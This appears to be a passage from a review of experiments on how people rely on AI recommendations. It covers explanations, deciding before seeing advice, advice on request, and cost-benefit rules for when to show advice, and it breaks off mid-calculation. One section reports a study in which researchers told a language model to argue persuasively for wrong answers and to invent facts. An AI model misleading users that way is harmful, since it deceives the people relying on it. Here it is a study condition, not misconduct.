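*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on such reasons. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. For each of 20 cases, they saw a short table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly study time, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

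The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the four displays (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The most persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overdone. People also took longer to decide with that style, even though timing started only when the whole explanation was on the screen.

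Thirty percent of the people who saw only the AI's predictions scored higher than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive groups. That difference could be due to chance. The experiment had no unaided group. It also paid everyone a flat $5, so participants had little reason to study the explanations closely. Its result still agrees well with Haag's average.

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20, gave each student ten questions and paid them for each right answer. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. The students' accuracy was 48.5% with only the AI's answer, 47.0% with a probability for each option, 55.5% with an expert's explanation and 72.5% with an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

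Applying the accuracy formula to the students' separate responses to right and wrong advice gives the same 48.5% and 72.5%. Each group saw 120 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones. With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed 107 of the right ones instead of 75 and corrected 38 of the wrong ones instead of 22. They made 48 more right decisions out of 200, a gain of 24 percentage points. Two-thirds of the gain came from accepting right advice and one-third from correcting wrong advice.

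The gain is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from only 20 people per group and a single set of ten questions. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one is probably a copying mistake, although the percentages are consistent.

The way the researchers produced these explanations may account for part of the effect. They asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, so a student who received a wrong recommendation also saw a comment on the right answer and could compare both with the passage. This is more useful than four sentences in favour of a wrong answer. No group received a one-sided explanation from the same model, so the experiment can't show how much the comments on the other options mattered.

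The same researchers found no such gain on visual puzzles in a separate experiment with 100 students. Students who saw a written explanation followed 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of the wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities followed 76% and corrected 37.5%. By the formula, accuracy was 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, and the researchers found no significant difference between any of the groups with AI. The comparison is also loose, because the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, and because some groups had answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from a specialised vision model.

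### Arguments for and against the answer

If comments on several options help people catch errors, an explanation that gives arguments for both sides should help too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high school graduates, with 25 people in each of five groups. Each person saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were right. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

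One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
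| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The paper's abstract describes two-sided explanations as the only ones that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its results don't support so strong a claim. Accuracy was the same, 60.4%, with two-sided explanations and with reasoning traces. People who read the trace accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the gap was almost the same for people who read two-sided explanations. Even the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, compared with showing the answer alone.

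Of the two best displays, showing arguments on both sides made people accept fewer wrong answers, while showing traces made them accept more right ones. Which is more useful depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would judge 69% of its answers correctly with the trace and 65% with both arguments. They would judge 80% correctly by accepting every answer. Someone who stands to lose far more from accepting a wrong answer than from rejecting a right one might still prefer to see both arguments.

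Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point advantage over the answer alone amounts to 13 judgements and could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are worth testing in a larger trial, but designers can't yet rely on them.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide here. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But R1 generated the trace while working towards its answer, and a different model, which had no part in producing that answer, wrote the argument.

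### Showing the parts of a recommendation

Splitting a recommendation into parts also gives people more to judge. In an experiment on used-car prices with 240 participants, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's overall verdict along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. They also varied whether the verdicts came with written explanations. The AI was right on 75% of the cars.

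People's accuracy rose from 61.8% with the overall verdict alone to 66.9% with separate verdicts and explanations. They followed 77% of the AI's correct recommendations instead of 68%, but caught only 35% of its errors instead of 44%. The separate verdicts and explanations would therefore have made people less accurate if the AI had been right on fewer than about 47% of cars and people had behaved the same way.

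Showing the separate verdicts had almost no effect on decisions when they conflicted, although the researchers had expected conflict to warn people to look harder. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but catch fewer errors (25% instead of 37.5%). Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from GPT-5.1, so they could share the same mistake, but participants seem to have treated them as independent opinions.

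The next table splits the gains in these experiments, in percentage points, into gains from following right advice and gains from dealing correctly with wrong advice. Each row compares a display against showing the recommendation alone. For the exam problems, dealing correctly with wrong advice required only rejecting it, not finding the right answer.

| Display | From right advice | From wrong advice |
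|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic, ChatGPT-5's explanation | +16.0 | +8.0 |
| Law-school logic, expert's explanation | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Used cars, explanation | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Used cars, explanation and separate verdicts | +7.2 | −2.0 |
| Exam problems, argument for | +6.8 | −1.9 |
| Exam problems, arguments for and against | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | +7.3 | +0.1 |

Every display made people follow more of the correct advice, but a designer could get that effect more easily by telling people to trust the AI. The figures in the second column are harder to raise. The clearest increases there came from explanations of the logic questions and from arguments on both sides of the exam problems.

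### When checking is cheaper than solving

According to the leading account, whether an explanation helps depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets someone confirm or reject the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking the advice takes as much work as doing the task, most people will either do the task themselves or accept the advice without checking it.

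Suppose a mistake on a small loan costs the bank $100 and the AI is right 95% of the time. Accepting its recommendation costs 0.05 × $100, or $5, on average. Assessing the application from scratch takes $10 of the officer's time, so she is right not to bother. Now the explanation names the income figure behind the recommendation, and she can compare it with the payslip for $1. If this check reveals a share x of the AI's errors, and she can then put them right at little cost, it pays when

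x × 0.05 × $100 > $1

Checking an explanation is worthwhile if it reveals more than a fifth of the errors. An explanation can fail because checking it takes too long or because the check would give the same result if the recommendation were wrong. For example, "The instalment is 38% of income" takes seconds to confirm, but it is just as true of a borrower who would have repaid.

Most of the results fit the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the advice. Written explanations of a visual puzzle didn't help, and they were hard to check without working out the pattern again. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the explanation used facts that participants already had, and checking could not settle whether a student with two absences would pass. The used-car explanations also gave reasons for the verdict but no new evidence about the car. With the logic questions,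 by contrast, students could check whether each comment followed from a short passage.

The exam problems allow a closer test because Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem. The account predicts the largest benefit for people who could follow a solution but would struggle to produce one. Among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. Those who couldn't solve it gained less, from 46.7% to 56.7%. Those who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, scoring 80.0%, compared with 61.5% with both arguments. The pattern matches the prediction, but these subgroups are small, and the last figure in particular may be a fluke.

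Other results don't fit well with the idea that explanations help more when they are easier to check. The expert's explanations of the logic questions were also short, written in plain language and easy to compare with the passage, but people's accuracy was 17 points lower with them than with ChatGPT-5's. People did as well with a raw reasoning trace, which is long and laborious to check, as with two tidy arguments. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been clearer, and readers of the trace may have spotted places where the model got stuck, but these are after-the-fact explanations. None of these researchers measured how long it took to check an explanation. A proper test would keep the task the same and vary only the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes.

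The account also implies that people will check more when they have more to gain. Marusich and colleagues paid participants a fixed sum, as did Mishra and colleagues. Explanations looked more useful in the experiments on logic questions and exam problems, where participants earned money for accuracy. Payment can't fully explain the difference, because the students who didn't benefit from explanations of visual puzzles also earned money for accuracy.

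An explanation may make people less inclined to check an AI's advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with or without a feature attribution for the AI's recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one more often. After the researchers adjusted for these two attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make that mistake.

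These links come from a questionnaire after the task, so they don't prove that one attitude caused another. But they suggest how an explanation could make one officer more critical and another more complacent, leaving average accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Learning from results

A user who can't check an answer might still learn from experience how far to trust the AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them. On the first four of those five, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Some students saw the correct answer after each question and the rest never did.

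Some students discussed each question with the assistant, a language model that the researchers had told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to invent facts. Others saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers had picked a question that the student had already answered correctly and was, on average, 95% sure about. The table gives the share of students who ended up with the wrong answer.

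| Assistant's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students were no better at resisting an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 48% and 38% could be chance. With feedback, they learned quickly, and 21% gave in to the bad assistant, compared with 67% to the good one. A good record made people easier to mislead on the one occasion when the assistant was wrong, and anyone who uses a very accurate AI faces the same risk.

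The hint is a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment also shows the effect of adding arguments to wrong advice. Across all groups, 42% of students gave up a right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. A conversation involves more than an explanation, and few real assistants are instructed to mislead. Still, the students were nearly certain of their answers and had been warned that the adviser might be wrong.

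They did partly notice the bad advice. In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-wrong assistant averaged 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. Yet 89% of students with the always-wrong assistant and 90% with the always-right one adopted its answer to a final question they had been unsure about. Asking users whether they had doubts about the AI would have revealed some doubt here, but it wouldn't have predicted whether they followed its advice.

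Feedback on past answers teaches people how reliable an assistant is overall, but it helps them less in spotting which new recommendation is wrong. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. Loan officers rarely get feedback on every case, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

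### What users know about their own ability

People also decide whether to follow advice based on how sure they are of their own answer. When the AI disagreed with the 27 students in the puzzle experiment, those with the lowest confidence switched to its answer 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 36% of the time. This strategy works well for people whose confidence matches their ability, but it leads overconfident experts to reject advice they need.

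*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes an experiment on whether explanations can correct such overconfidence. In the experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four flats to within 10%. For each flat, they could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI without seeing the AI's prediction. Before starting, one group studied charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's prices in general. The other group got no explanation.

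Agents without the charts expected to be right 54% of the time but were right 11% of the time, an overestimate of 43 points. Those with the charts expected 44% and achieved 14%, which reduced the overestimate to 29 points. The small rise in accuracy could be chance, so the overestimate shrank because agents expected less of themselves. The charts didn't significantly change their opinion of the AI's accuracy. The researchers report that agents who judged themselves more accurately handed over more flats and made better choices about which ones to hand over.

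In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay. Across the two experiments, the effect appeared mainly when the charts showed people that the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who has always ignored whether an applicant is a new client may start to wonder how well she judges new clients when she sees that the AI gives this factor a lot of weight.

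Explanations of the visual puzzles, by contrast, made students more confident without making them more accurate. The timing and content of the explanations may be the reason. The students read an argument for an answer already on the screen, whereas the estate agents learned about a different way of pricing flats before seeing any of the cases. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

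Lower confidence isn't always an improvement. These estate agents were so overconfident that almost any loss of confidence brought them closer to the truth. But an agent who prices flats well could look at charts from an AI that had learned a misleading pattern, begin to doubt her sound method, and hand over cases she would have got right.

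## Showing the recommendation first, later or only on request

The loan officer's screen can show "refuse" as soon as she opens a file, after she has entered her own decision, or only when she clicks a button. She therefore sees the same recommendation at different stages of her thinking. The table lists the main arrangements, in which either the user or a fixed rule determines when advice appears. Some other systems withhold advice when their confidence in it is low.

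| Arrangement | What the officer sees | Why it might help her catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| With the case | The file and the recommendation together | She can check the recommendation as she reads |
| After a first judgement | The file, then the recommendation once she has entered a decision, which she can still change | She weighs the file before the AI's answer can influence her |
| After a delay | The file alone for, say, 30 seconds | She has time to start forming a view |
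| On request | The file and a button | She can leave the advice hidden when she is sure |
| Only on disagreement | The recommendation, if it differs from the decision she has entered | She knows which files need another look |
| No single answer | Several options, or a summary of the evidence | She still has to choose |

### Anchoring on the AI and on oneself

Anchoring is a person's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, even after seeing evidence against it. A loan officer who sees the AI's recommendation to refuse first may look through the file for reasons to refuse, find the high instalment and stop before she reaches the letter about the applicant's new job.

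But people also anchor on their own answers. Once the officer has entered "approve", she may dismiss a correct recommendation to refuse, because accepting it means admitting a mistake and reopening a file she had finished. Deciding first therefore helps most when her first answer is good.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects in 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after completing their own list, which they could then change.

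A finding at 59% is almost as likely as one at 60%, so a large jump in diagnoses at that point suggests that people are reacting to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below 60% as present and 48% of those just above it. For those who decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle's larger effect on the first group came mostly from less serious findings. On critical findings, the two groups agreed with the AI's flags about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists took more care with them.

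The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Those 70 were about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than the radiologists who saw its advice first, and they rated the advice as less useful.

Radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, they were less accurate than the other group when the AI was right (94% vs. 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% vs. 62%). Across all findings, their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so deciding first didn't take longer.

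### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick, intuitive judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the same idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

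Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three forcing steps: they had to choose first, wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing steps, whose effects did not differ significantly.

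| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People without AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. Showing the advice immediately removed almost all of this ability, and the forcing steps restored less than half of what was lost. However, the forcing steps did not change overall accuracy. The accuracy formula implies that people followed about 72% of the right advice when it appeared immediately and about 67% after a forcing step. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this drop nearly cancelled the gain on the meals it got wrong.

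Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings may pick one that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with a high and a low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing helped mainly the high group, but their data only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. A gap appears only in the share who also chose the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing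 designs less than immediate advice, while the low group's ratings barely differed.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output is impractical when that output is a long document, because the user would have to write one herself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead had people answer questions about a language model's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. In an experiment with 214 people, asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Combining both exercises didn't help further and may have been worse than using one.

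### Doctors who changed their minds

*Who Goes First?* suggests that experts who decide first will mostly ignore the AI. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a better result from deciding first, in a study of physicians who thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Some had no AI, some saw its advice with the patient's information, and some saw it after making a first diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and best calibrated, and those without AI did worst. Diagnosing first led them to study the patient's information more thoroughly and engage more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

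The two groups may have differed because the physicians could examine the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists saw only triangles and confidence figures. The radiologists also had to go back into a list of 33 findings to change anything. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

The best time to show a recommendation may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding before they saw the recommendation helped them with cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on hard ones. The proposed reason is that contradicting experts after they have decided threatens their professional identity and makes them resist the advice. A simpler explanation, which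 could also be true, is that first diagnoses are wrong more often in hard cases, so sticking to them does more harm.

### Advice only when the AI disagrees

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one of their three experiments, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer beside the photographs. For other pairs, they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their accuracy was 92.3% when the answer was always visible and 93.2% when it appeared only after a disagreement. The difference was not significant. The table shows where the errors came from.

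| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Advice always visible | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Saw the AI's wrong answer and accepted it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

When the AI's answer appeared, people used it fairly well, switching to it in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. But this arrangement can't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share, and people shared about a quarter of the AI's errors. Participants knew the rule, so they could take the absence of advice as a sign that the AI agreed with them.

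Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, the full count shows the opposite. When advice was delayed, participants rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, but their final decision matched its wrong answer 28 times per 1,000, compared with 21 when advice was always visible.

### Why the experiments disagree

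Much of the disagreement disappears when right and wrong advice are counted separately. The next table compares each arrangement with the one that shows advice alongside the case. The last column gives the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would balance, assuming people would behave the same way with a more or less accurate AI.

| Experiment | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Better than advice with the case if the AI's accuracy is |
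|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, any forcing step (Buçinca and colleagues) | 72% → 67% | 8% → 27% | below about 79% |
| Dog X-rays, deciding first (Fogliato and colleagues) | 96% → 94% | 62% → 66% | below about 67% |
| Faces, advice only on disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | 94% → 96% | 72% → 62% | above about 85% |

These thresholds are rough, especially for the X-rays, where the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The physicians who diagnosed first avoided the trade-off between the two columns because they became better at telling right advice from wrong. Changing the order seems to help most when people can do the task reasonably well alone and have some way to judge the AI's answer.

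### Who asks for advice, and what they do with it

When advice appears only on request, the user stays in control and can form her own view before asking for it. This protects her only if she asks in the right cases and judges the answer critically.

How often people ask varies greatly with the task. In another of their experiments, Kokje and colleagues gave 80 people a key that revealed the AI's answer, and participants used it for 26.5% of the face pairs. This task took only a moment, and people could do it well alone. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat and could ask to see a language model's plan. They asked for it in 81% of cases, with 126 people asking every time and 16 never asking.

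People were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in their own planning and more in the AI's. The interface can also keep people from getting advice. In a forecasting experiment with 69 people, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found that when getting AI advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try and others tried but failed. A low request rate may mean that a button is hard to find or use.

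In the face-matching task, people who asked for the AI's answer followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. They may have asked because they were unsure, which would have left them little basis for rejecting the answer. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but missed its help on pairs they had misjudged. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer appeared automatically.

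The effect was different when the AI's answer was always visible and people could ask for its score for how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs, and more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). They also followed the AI less after asking, probably because they had asked out of doubt. Since most of the AI's answers were right, this doubt made them less accurate overall. Designers therefore can't assume that people ask for a hidden recommendation for the same reasons they ask for a hidden detail about it.

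People who ask for advice don't necessarily check it. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each of the language model's plans. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who asked for advice, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. However, those who asked covered more of the steps in a reference answer (55% compared with 27%). People chose whether to ask, so other differences between them may explain part of both gaps.

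### Giving up "I don't know"

The largest test of on-demand advice measured whether people would still admit that they didn't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model almost always got wrong, so participants who followed it were not sensibly using a reliable tool.

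In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI for advice declined 6%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the shares were 35% without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments, people with AI advice and no money at stake got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. They attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

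Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they should have declined any question they thought they would probably get wrong. In an experiment that reminded them of this before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and got 32% wrong, losing about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those who could ask the AI declined 8%, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents. The money did make them a little more careful, since they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake.

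Having to ask for advice offered little protection. People who faced the same payments but got advice automatically declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, much like those who had to ask. The comparison is loose because the two groups were in separate experiments. It is also unclear how far the results apply to better advice, since Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test how people would behave with an AI that is usually right. Answering more questions with such an AI's help is often sensible.

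### Options or evidence instead of an answer

A single answer may act as an anchor, and showing several might leave people freer to think. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five specialists had rated in advance. The AI showed one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI.

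| Display | Chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Contrary to expectation, physicians did best with the most direct advice, a single recommendation, even though the AI's recommendations were worse than the choices physicians made without it. The nine-point gain over no AI could be due to chance, because the only statistically significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid.

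The physicians seem to have benefited by adapting the advice. When a recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different drug decision, in 39% of cases, compared with 26% without AI. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than those further away. Anchoring would also pull people towards the AI's answer, and it may have helped here because good treatments were often close to bad recommendations. The accuracy formula does not capture this effect when it treats each recommendation as something to accept or reject.

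Some physicians who were shown a list of options found it frustrating to see opposing treatments with similar support, and many who were shown options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Poor advice about what to avoid can also mislead physicians, who chose the treatments it warned against in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% without AI.

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and show only evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this under time pressure with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other specialists. The clinicians listened to simulated reports on injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, the screen showed a running summary of the findings and marked abnormal values. In others, the same summary ended with a recommendation, which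 was wrong a quarter of the time.

Participants made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI and about two-thirds of the time with both the summary and the recommendation. The summary alone was not clearly better than no AI or clearly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so it is unclear how much the recommendation added. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to include a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared.

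People may learn more when AI shows them evidence without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an earlier nutrition experiment in which people learned more from explanations alone than they did without AI, while people who received recommendations after deciding learned nothing extra. A hospital that trains junior doctors might accept slightly less help with today's cases if it improves the doctors' judgement later.

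### Choosing an arrangement

A designer should first consider how much time the user has. If the user has only seconds, delaying the recommendation or requiring a decision before showing it may use up time they need. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when advice came before their own decision. In an emergency, the screen can show evidence as it arrives and add the recommendation as soon as there is enough information to support it.

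When officers have more time, the best point to show the recommendation depends partly on how their skill compares with the AI's. The bank can give officers past applications without AI and see how often they are right on the ones the AI gets wrong. If they get only 10% of those right, they would catch few of the AI's errors on their own, and the recommendation may as well appear with the file. If they get 50% right alone but only 20% when they see the AI's answer first, having them decide before seeing it could recover some of the difference. The test also shows how often officers and the AI make the same mistake, which would go uncaught if the bank showed advice only when the two disagreed.

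The last step is to compare the cost of each error with the cost of the extra time. Deciding first is worthwhile if

(1 − p)·g·M > p·s·W + t

The AI's accuracy is again p. When the officer decides first, she corrects an extra share g of the wrong recommendations and rejects an extra share s of the right ones. M is the loss from following a wrong recommendation, W is the loss from rejecting a right one, and t is the loss from the added time.

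Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and deciding first changes the officer's behaviour as much as the forcing steps did in the meal experiment, so that g is 0.19 and s is 0.05. A bad loan costs the bank $2,000, and refusing a sound borrower costs it $500. When the AI recommends approval, deciding first saves 0.2 × 0.19 × $2,000 = $76 and loses 0.8 × 0.05 × $500 = $20, a gain of $56 before counting time. When the AI recommends refusal, following a wrong recommendation costs $500 and rejecting a right one costs $2,000, so deciding first saves $19 and loses $80.

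The bank has to use the same order for both kinds of recommendation, because if it delayed only the recommendations to approve, officers would soon learn what a delay meant. If four in five recommendations are to approve, having officers decide first gains about $33 per application on average, so it is worthwhile if the extra time costs less than that. With a 95% accurate AI and the same behaviour, deciding first would lose money on both kinds of recommendation even if it took no extra time. The officers' actual values of g and s may be quite different, and the bank can measure them by trying both orders on past loans.

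## Letting the system decide when to advise

When a bank makes its loan officers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, every application takes longer, including the many where the recommendation changes nothing. The system could instead estimate how much its recommendation would improve the officer's decision on each application, and show it only when the expected improvement outweighs the interruption. This calculation comes from 1990s research on office software.

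### A rule for office software

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Opening her calendar at the right day saved her several steps if she did, but was a nuisance if she didn't. LookOut learned to estimate the chance from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

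Horvitz compared the expected value of acting with the expected value of doing nothing. Suppose opening the calendar saves 15 seconds when the user wants it and wastes 5 seconds when she doesn't. If the chance that she wants it is p, acting is worthwhile when

p × 15 > (1 − p) × 5

This holds when p is above 25%. LookOut could also ask the user what she wanted when it was too unsure to act. If it wrongly did nothing, she only had to click an icon on the screen to start it herself.

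The cost of an interruption depends on what the user is doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; originally 1999) estimates this from her calendar, the sound in her office and her use of the mouse and keyboard. Suppose an email loses 10 cents of value a minute and she would check her inbox in 20 minutes anyway. Telling her now is worth $2. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that she is in a meeting, where an alert costs $5, and a 40% chance that she is browsing, where it costs 50 cents. The expected cost is $3.20, which is more than $2, so the alert should wait. Combining several messages into one alert, an option also considered in the paper, spreads the cost of the interruption over all of them.

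### What one recommendation is worth

The same reasoning applies to advice about a decision. A recommendation that the user follows helps if it prevents a mistake and does harm if it causes one. The system should show the recommendation if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm plus the burden of interrupting her.

A hypothetical user is wrong 30% of the time. When she is wrong, the AI is right in 80% of cases, and she follows it in 70% of those. When she is right, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and she follows it in 30% of those.

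gain = 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168

loss = 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.021

Showing the recommendation is worth 0.147 correct decisions per case, or about 15 in every 100. Now keep everything else the same but let the user be right 95% of the time:

gain = 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.028

loss = 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0285

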